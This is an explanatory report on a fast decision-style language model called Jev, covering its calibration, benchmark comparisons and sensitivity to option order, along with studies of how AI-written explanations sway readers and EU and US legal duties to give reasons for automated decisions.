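TypeSafe says it trains Jev to be calibrated, and independent tests partly support this. Deußer and colleagues ran Jev on 37 public datasets and found a calibration error of only 0.028 across 279,925 Choice answers. The error was much larger on some hard tasks, reaching 0.279 on a dataset of emotions where Jev was right 58.5% of the time. When asked about many rare labels in one request, Jev gave "yes" an average probability of 21%, although only 4% of the labels applied. Choosing new thresholds on training examples raised Jev's F1 score for spotting unfair contract terms from 0.50 to 0.75.

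The researchers also read probabilities directly from Qwen3.8-27B, an ordinary open language model. Jev scored higher on 27 of the 37 datasets, but the two were about equally well calibrated on average (0.074 and 0.075). Some of Jev's lead may come from test questions in its training data. The researchers suspect this because Jev did unusually well on one benchmark's calculation problems.

### Writing the reasons first

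Leaving out the text can improve the decision. *Scored vs. Generated Readouts in Behavioral Language Models* tested this with ordinary language models that predicted, for example, whether a shopper would use a coupon. In the scored version, software read the probability of YES immediately. In the generated version, software read the probability of YES after the model had written two to four sentences of reasoning. The paper compared the two versions by AUC, the chance that a shopper who acted gets a higher score than one who didn't. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

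| Model and task | Scored | After a written rationale | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on invented personas, online vouchers | 0.664 | 0.519 | 14.5 |
| Trained to write rationales, grocery coupons | 0.721 | 0.584 | 13.7 |
| Trained on the same task, US grocery campaigns | 0.808 | 0.778 | 3.0 |
| GPT-5.5, US grocery campaigns | 0.824 | 0.810 | 1.4 |
| No special training, grocery coupons | 0.591 | 0.613 | −2.2 |

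GPT-5.5 doesn't expose its probabilities, so it had to write a number before or after the prose. The scored version ranked shoppers better in 12 of 13 combinations of model and task. The paper gives a probability of 0.003 for such a result by chance, which is probably too low because many combinations share models or shoppers.

The poor ranking in the second row was more closely related to what the rationales left out than to how extreme the probabilities were. After the model had written its rationale, 87% of its probabilities fell below 0.02 or above 0.98, but an untrained model pushed 68% of its probabilities to the extremes on another task and lost only 3.9 points. The best predictor of coupon use was how often the customer had used coupons before. The correlation between this rate and the model's predictions fell from 0.72 to 0.31 once the model wrote reasons. Only 17% of the rationales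 mentioned the rate, and many made stock remarks about price instead. The model trained on the US campaigns lost little, and its rationales often opened with the most useful predictor.

Probabilities that rank customers better can still be worse calibrated. One model's scored probabilities averaged 76%, although only 20% of the customers used the coupon, while its probabilities after a rationale averaged 21%. A shop could use the scored probabilities to pick its thousand best prospects, but not to estimate how many will respond. When this model was asked for a number from 0 to 100 before any verdict, its answers were well calibrated and ranked customers almost as well.

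These results are consistent with the finding that models need to write out their reasoning on hard mathematics. A shopper's past behavior is already in the prompt, so the model has little to work out, and a plausible explanation can distract it from that behavior.

### Jev against models that write

Vendors' comparisons favor their own models. Snowflake reports the highest score among 72 models, but it ran the test itself on the 29 benchmarks its interface could handle. *TypedBench* (2026) points out that TypeSafe's evaluation compares Jev with the average of two language models rather than with correct answers.

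Independent researchers found that Jev matched much more expensive models on some tasks and fell far behind on others. *Jev in Medicine* (Madrid-García and Merino-Barbancho, 2026) compared it with OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol at medium reasoning effort. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (Li, Miao and colleagues, 2026) compared it with GPT-6 Astra at choosing the better of two answers written by other models.

| Task | Items | Jev | GPT-6 model |
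|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about medical research abstracts | 500 | 78.4% | 78.2% |
| Medical exam questions | 1,373 | 74.8% | 82.7% |
| Difficult diagnoses | 915 | 59.8% | 82.4% |
| Judging ordinary answers | 1,500 | 92.5% | 92.5% |
| Judging answers to difficult problems | 350 | 78.6% | 93.1% |

Jev cost 8 cents for all the medical questions, including 34 further cases, while GPT-6 Sol cost $6.87. When used as a judge, Jev cost less than 0.5% as much as GPT-6 Astra and typically answered in 0.15 seconds.

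In the judging tests, Jev kept up when it could read the verdict directly from the text, such as when checking an answer against supplied evidence (87.3% against 88.4%). It fell behind when it had to work the verdict out, most of all on logic puzzles (68.4% against 95.9%). The cause of the medical gap is less obvious. GPT-6 Sol still got 79.2% of the difficult diagnoses right with reasoning switched off, so it may know more medicine or be better at combining the details of a long case.

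The medical exam included 100 questions about an organ that doesn't exist. Jev chose a specific medical answer for 52 of them, "none of the above" for 38 and "I don't know" for only 10. "I don't know" was the correct answer to 162 questions in all. Jev chose it for 10.5% of them and GPT-6 Sol for 8.6%.

### The order of the options

Song, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Jev-Style System One Models*, gave two versions of Jev 1,700 hard questions with the answer options in eight different orders. Accuracy stayed near 50% and varied by less than 2 points, because Jev gained about as many right answers as it lost. But 27% to 28% of the answers that were right in the first order were wrong in at least one of the others. When the researchers repeated the original order eight times, only about 9% of the initially right answers failed, so most of the failures came from the reordering.

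When the answer options were reordered, four of the six ordinary language models in the study kept more of their right answers than Jev, and two kept fewer. Of the 487 questions that every model had first answered correctly, GPT-6.1 Sol got 98.4% right in all eight orders, and Jev got about 85%. The questions had 4 to 32 options, so reordering may have less effect on a choice between approving and denying a refund. A shop can test this by swapping the two options.

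### What a single pass can't decide

*What Can't Jev Decide?* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested Jev on logs of several people joining and leaving projects. Jev always found what happened on a given day. Its accuracy fell to between 53% and 80%, depending on the length of the log, when it had to identify which projects a person belonged to after 16 changes. It was right every time when the log contained only that person's entries. Jev could combine the changes, but similar records about other people interfered.

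Adding a summary of the current state helped only if the summary was correct. If the summary omitted the latest change, Jev usually followed it, even though Jev also had the full log. On logs of up to 8,000 tokens, Jev rejected 70% of outdated summaries when asked to check them, while Qwen3.8-27B rejected 95% when it could reason in writing first. Jev's confidence was almost no help in finding the errors it copied from outdated summaries.

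Yang and colleagues then used 738 items from existing benchmarks. Jev correctly answered 97.5% of the items that Qwen3.8-27B could answer without written reasoning, and 74% of the rest. Qwen with written reasoning got 97% of that second group right, but the comparison favors Qwen because the researchers had used its answers to exclude doubtful items. They also let Jev hand questions to a stronger model, but it did so for only 3 of the 40 questions it got wrong.

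In another study, even decision models that had read the facts correctly often chose the wrong action. A shop whose orders go through exchanges and partial refunds should therefore have code work out the current state of each order, rather than ask a decision model to infer it from the history.

### Setting a threshold

A developer can accept Jev's decision when its top probability is high and send the other cases to a stronger model. Li and colleagues tested this on 1,610 pairs of answers, using a probability threshold fixed in advance and GPT-6 Astra as the stronger model. Jev sent 31% of the pairs to GPT-6 Astra, and the combination was 0.9 points more accurate than GPT-6 Astra alone at 41% of the cost. On two harder collections, with thresholds set on 100 labeled examples from each, Jev sent 74% to GPT-6 Astra, and the combination matched that model's accuracy but cost only a quarter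 less.

A threshold that works for one task may fail on another. When Jev gave its answer a probability of at least 0.9, it was right on 93.4% of the medical exam questions but only 75.9% of the difficult diagnoses. PromptQL, which sells data tools for use with Jev, repeats TypeSafe's suggestion to start by acting automatically on answers above 0.9 and sending those below 0.5 to a person. A company should first check these thresholds on its own cases.

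### No reason to inspect

If the shop used a decision model and emailed only the result, it wouldn't tell the customer that they had opened the kettle. But it would also lose a possible warning that the decision was wrong. In the code reviews that Jin and Chen studied, a "yes" next to a description of a fault at least gave the developer a reason to look again, which a bare "yes" with a probability of 0.95 wouldn't do.

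If a customer asks for the reason, a person or another language model has to write one from the input and the answer, without a rule number or other record of how the decision was made. *Scored vs. Generated Readouts* describes an example of the risk, in which a model wrote training rationales for outcomes it was given. When the customer had not acted, about half of the drafts gave a disqualifying reason that was false for that customer. Requiring every cited fact to appear in the prompt removed these false reasons. The cited facts are then correct, but the decision may still have had a cause other than the stated reason.

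The shop can get better evidence by changing the input and asking again, which takes little time with a model this fast. Delaunay ran 512 versions of a text, each with different words removed, through open decision models in 1.3 to 3.2 seconds and calculated how much each word mattered. He also planted known rules to test whether the method would find them. Rules that either of two facts could trigger were the hardest to find, because removing one fact barely changes a probability that is already close to 1. The method detected the link between the two facts in 57% to 82% of these cases when it used probabilities, and in 89% to 100% when it used log-odds, which still change noticeably when the probability is close to 1. The method produces a table of numbers, however, and a language model that describes the table in words may get the direction of an effect wrong.

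The application has to handle everything else. PromptQL advises developers to log what they would need to replay a decision: the input, the exact wording of the question, Jev's answer with its probabilities, the model version, the threshold in use and anything a person did about the case. *TypedBench* reports an outside test in which rephrasing a question changed accuracy by 33 points, so the exact wording matters. PromptQL calls this log the explanation, but the shop can use it only to repeat a decision and see who approved it, not to find out why the model chose "deny". PromptQL also recommends that people review a sample of the confident answers. Without that review, an error like the ones Jev copied from outdated summaries could pass every threshold.

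## How explanations affect readers, and when the law requires them

A wrong explanation can do harm even when the decision is right. The owner of the sealed kettle sends in a photo of the box and gets a second refusal. A loan applicant whose letter cites low savings might save for a year and then ask for the same 48-month loan, although the long term had raised the estimated risk far more than the low savings had. When the decision is wrong, a convincing explanation may persuade the person who should have caught the error. Most of the experiments on readers concern this danger. Researchers give people advice that is sometimes wrong and vary what comes with it.

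### Puzzles and logic questions

*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with university students. In the first, 27 students solved visual puzzles with a missing panel. They answered alone, then could revise their answer after seeing the AI's, and again after seeing an explanation in the form of text or a heat map. Seeing the AI's answer raised their accuracy from 37.0% to 49.8% but hardly changed their confidence. The explanation did not improve accuracy further, which was 48.8% afterwards, but it raised their confidence from 3.61 to 3.81 on a five-point scale.

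In the second experiment, 100 students in five groups of 20 each solved ten puzzles. Four groups saw an AI's answers, of which six were right and four wrong. Students who also saw a written explanation rejected a wrong answer and found the right one in 13 of 80 cases (16.2%). Students who saw the AI's probability for each option did so in 30 of 80 cases (37.5%).

This apparently large difference fell just short of the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.055 in a test across the four kinds of support). The explanations came from Claude 3.7 Sonnet and the probabilities from a network trained on such puzzles, so the two groups saw different mistakes, and one set may have been easier to spot. All four groups with AI advice got between 53.5% and 60.5% of the puzzles right, with no significant differences between them. The AI alone would have got 60%.

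The third experiment, with 80 students, used logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. The AI's answers were again right six times in ten.

| Shown with the AI's answer | Followed right advice | Corrected wrong advice | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
| Explanation by an expert | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
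| Explanation by ChatGPT-5 | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

Here the model's explanations clearly helped. The students who read them were the only group to beat the AI alone. Cohen and colleagues suggest that verbal explanations work better for verbal problems than for visual ones. The probabilities were also a poor warning of errors, because ChatGPT-5 was often very confident when it was wrong. The task, the model and the quality of the explanations all changed between the two experiments, so nobody can tell which change made the difference.

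One plausible reason is that an LSAT question contains everything a reader needs to check the argument, while a refusal letter does not. The letter's reader can see that the kettle is still sealed, but not whether the box affected the decision.

### Moles and rashes

The largest of these studies, *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025), tested 623 lay people and 153 primary care physicians. *Nature Medicine* published it in August 2026. The lay people judged whether a photo showed a melanoma or a harmless mole. Each saw 12 photos, and the AI was right about 10 of them. Some participants saw only the AI's prediction and confidence, while others also saw a heat map, similar photos or a written explanation. GPT-4V, an older OpenAI model, wrote the explanations for predictions made by a separate image classifier, much as a lender's language model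 explains a predictor's estimate.

The table shows how the advice changed lay people's accuracy, in percentage points.

| Shown with the prediction | AI right | AI wrong | All photos |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence only | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| Heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| Similar photos | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| Text | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

People followed the AI more when it came with a text, whether or not it was right. Compared with the bare prediction, the text added 4.8 points when the AI was right and cost 6.5 when it was wrong. If those effects stayed the same for better and worse classifiers, the text would raise average accuracy more than the bare prediction would whenever the AI was right more than

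6.5 / (4.8 + 6.5) ≈ 58%

of the time. Below about 61%, even the advice with text would do more harm than good, so on this measure the text wins wherever the advice is worth having. But average accuracy treats a missed melanoma and a needless visit to the doctor as equally bad. The overall differences between the four formats were also not significant, while the extra loss from wrong advice with a text was (p = 0.035).

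The quality of the text made surprisingly little difference. Three dermatologists rated every explanation, and when the AI was right, the advantage of text over heat maps and similar photos was most noticeable among the explanations they rated poorly. Zewe reports in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* that lay people found vague or generic explanations more convincing. The texts rarely contained invented symptoms. In one case, the classifier mistook a harmless mole for a melanoma, and the text described the mole's two halves as mismatched. That description would have passed a fact check, but it pushed readers toward the wrong diagnosis, since an unusual but harmless mole can look like that too.

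The physicians had the harder task of naming the disease in a photo. Wrong advice barely lowered their accuracy. The prediction alone helped them most (+25.8 points) and the text least (+17.7), though this difference could easily be due to chance. Xu and colleagues conclude that expertise protects doctors from bad explanations.

That may be true, but the physicians had little accuracy to lose. Before seeing any advice, they named the right disease first in only 11.5% of cases, so wrong advice could not have lowered their accuracy by 21 points. The comparison with 320 medical students on the same task is fairer. More of the students gave right answers only when the AI was right, a pattern the researchers call deference. But this measure also counts doctors who reject the AI's wrong answer but then can't name the right disease.

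Physicians deferred more to the AI when they saw its suggestion before making their own diagnosis. The increase was largest with text, at 19 percentage points, but the order made no significant difference to final accuracy. The researchers recommend that clinicians commit to a diagnosis first. In another study, *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, 76 dermatologists did slightly better with explanations (82.7%) than with predictions alone (79.9%), with 34 improving and 20 getting worse.

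### Reasons to reject a proposal

Explanations can also push reviewers in one direction. *The Narrative AI Advantage* (Lane, 2025) describes a field experiment in which 72 experts and 156 community screeners judged 48 proposals for a global health competition. One group worked without AI, one saw GPT-4's recommendation to pass or reject each proposal, and one saw the recommendation with a written rationale.

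*AI explanations can weaken independent judgment*, a summary of the results by the consultancy Okoone, reports that screeners agreed with GPT-4 about 75% of the time in both groups that saw its recommendations, compared with 54% in the group that didn't. Recommendations without a rationale brought screeners' decisions closer to those of a panel of four experts, but those with a rationale did not. Written reasons for rejection made screeners more willing to reject proposals, and they turned down more that the panel wanted to keep. The panel's opinion is only a benchmark, since nobody knows yet which proposals would have succeeded.

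The shop could have an employee approve every refusal before the email goes out. But if the employee starts by reading a fluent case for refusing, they may catch fewer mistakes than the shop expects. The shop would be safer showing the employee the order and the policy first, and the system's decision and reasons only after the employee has decided.

### The procedure "actually applied"

For a minor decision, such as one about a kettle, a company might be able to respond to these results by sending no explanation or by using a decision model that returns no text. But the law often requires reasons for credit and other decisions with serious effects.

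In Austria, a mobile phone operator refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria had found her credit standing insufficient. According to *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025), her credit score was good, so the stated reason must have made little sense to her. The GDPR, the EU's data protection law, entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions. One Austrian court found that Dun & Bradstreet had not provided it, and another asked the EU's highest court what the company had to do to comply.

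The Court of Justice of the European Union set a fairly demanding standard for explaining automated decisions in its judgment of February 27, 2025, in case C-203/22. According to the Court's summary, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the company must describe the "procedure and principles actually applied" so that the person can understand which of their data it used and how, and can challenge the decision. The Court suggests stating how far different data would have changed the result. Handing over the algorithm is not enough, because most people couldn't understand it. A company that wants to protect a trade secret must give the information to the authority or court, which then weighs the company's interests against the person's.

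The words "actually applied" are close to what researchers mean by "faithful". Even a sensible paragraph about what generally matters in credit scoring would not meet the requirement, and neither would a bare record such as `rule: R7`, which a customer could not understand. The company has to explain the procedure it really used in words an ordinary person can follow. The judgment also binds other national courts that face the same issue.

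### Logs and explanations under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act treats logs and explanations as separate duties. Article 12 requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. Article 86 gives people a right to a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The right applies when a decision based on certain high-risk systems has legal or similarly significant effects on a person, and that person believes it has harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights. The high-risk list includes systems that assess people's creditworthiness but not ordinary refund systems.

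Article 12's logging requirement and Article 86's explanation requirement are separate, so meeting one does not satisfy the other. Article 86 can also cover decisions that a person makes using an AI system's output, whereas the GDPR's rules on automated decisions mainly cover those made without meaningful human involvement. Article 86 applies only where other EU law does not already grant the same right.

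As of December 2026, the logging duty does not yet apply. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed it to December 2, 2027, for systems on the high-risk list, including credit assessment, and to August 2, 2028, for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Systems already on the market by the applicable date are exempt until their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030.

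The start date for Article 86 is less clear. The article is in a chapter that the regulation did not postpone, so it follows the general date in *Article 113*, August 2, 2026. But the right to an explanation depends on a system being high-risk, and the rules that classify systems as high-risk do not apply until December 2027. A rejected applicant could argue that the right exists now, while a lender could argue that no system counts as high-risk yet. The dispute matters less for fully automated credit decisions because the GDPR already requires an explanation.

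### Reasons for refusing a loan in the United States

American lenders have a narrower but more concrete duty. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, a lender that refuses credit must give a statement of reasons. *Circular 2023-03* (2023), from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), explains that the statement must be specific and give the principal reasons. In the copy published by Compliance Alliance, the reasons must also "relate to and accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". A lender can't tick the closest reason on the CFPB's sample form if the real reason is something else. If a template has no sentence for the true reason, the explanation will be wrong even when the sentence used matches its slot.

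The CFPB has since archived this circular, and in May 2025 it withdrew an earlier one on complex algorithms, *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022). Lenders must still give accurate reasons, because that duty comes from the statute and the regulation. Regulation B changed in 2026, but the changes listed in Goodwin's *CFPB Finalizes Rule To Scale Back ECOA Protections* (2026) are to other parts, such as the rules on indirect discrimination. National Mortgage Professional's *CFPB Issues AI Underwriting Guidance On Adverse Action Notices* reports that the CFPB issued a new circular on May 5, 2026, holding lenders that use machine learning to the same standard. Lenders should confirm that report with the CFPB before citing it.

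For the invented loan applicant, the principal reasons are the 48-month term and the low savings, not the credit history. Regulation B's official commentary doesn't require lenders to describe how or why a factor counted against an applicant, so the lender can write "length of loan term" without further explanation.

### Which reasons the record can supply

How much of a lawful explanation can come from the record depends on what made the decision.

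| The letter has to state | Rule engine | Predictor with attributions | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which data the decision used | The values that the rules read | The predictor's features | Everything in the prompt, whether or not it mattered |
| The main reasons | The rule that fired | The largest adverse attributions, if the method is sound | Not stored |
| What would have changed the result | Code can calculate it | The lender can rerun the predictor | The company can rerun the model, perhaps several times |

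When a shop's rule engine refuses a request, code can fill in nearly the whole letter explaining why, including that the shop would have accepted the same request 11 days earlier. A lender that uses a predictive model also has to justify its choice of attribution method, since SHAP and LIME can rank the same features differently.

If a language model made the decision, neither a "reason" field nor a log of the prompt and output reliably identifies the factors that led to a refusal. The company would have to look for them by changing the input and running the model again, as it would with a decision model that returns no text. This is a strong argument for making credit decisions with rules or a well-tested predictor.

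A faithful reason can also expose an error in the record, such as a mistyped purchase date. If the email gives the age of the purchase as the reason and states the date, the customer can send the receipt and get the refund. If it gives an opened box as the reason instead, the customer will argue about the box, and the wrong date will stay in the database.
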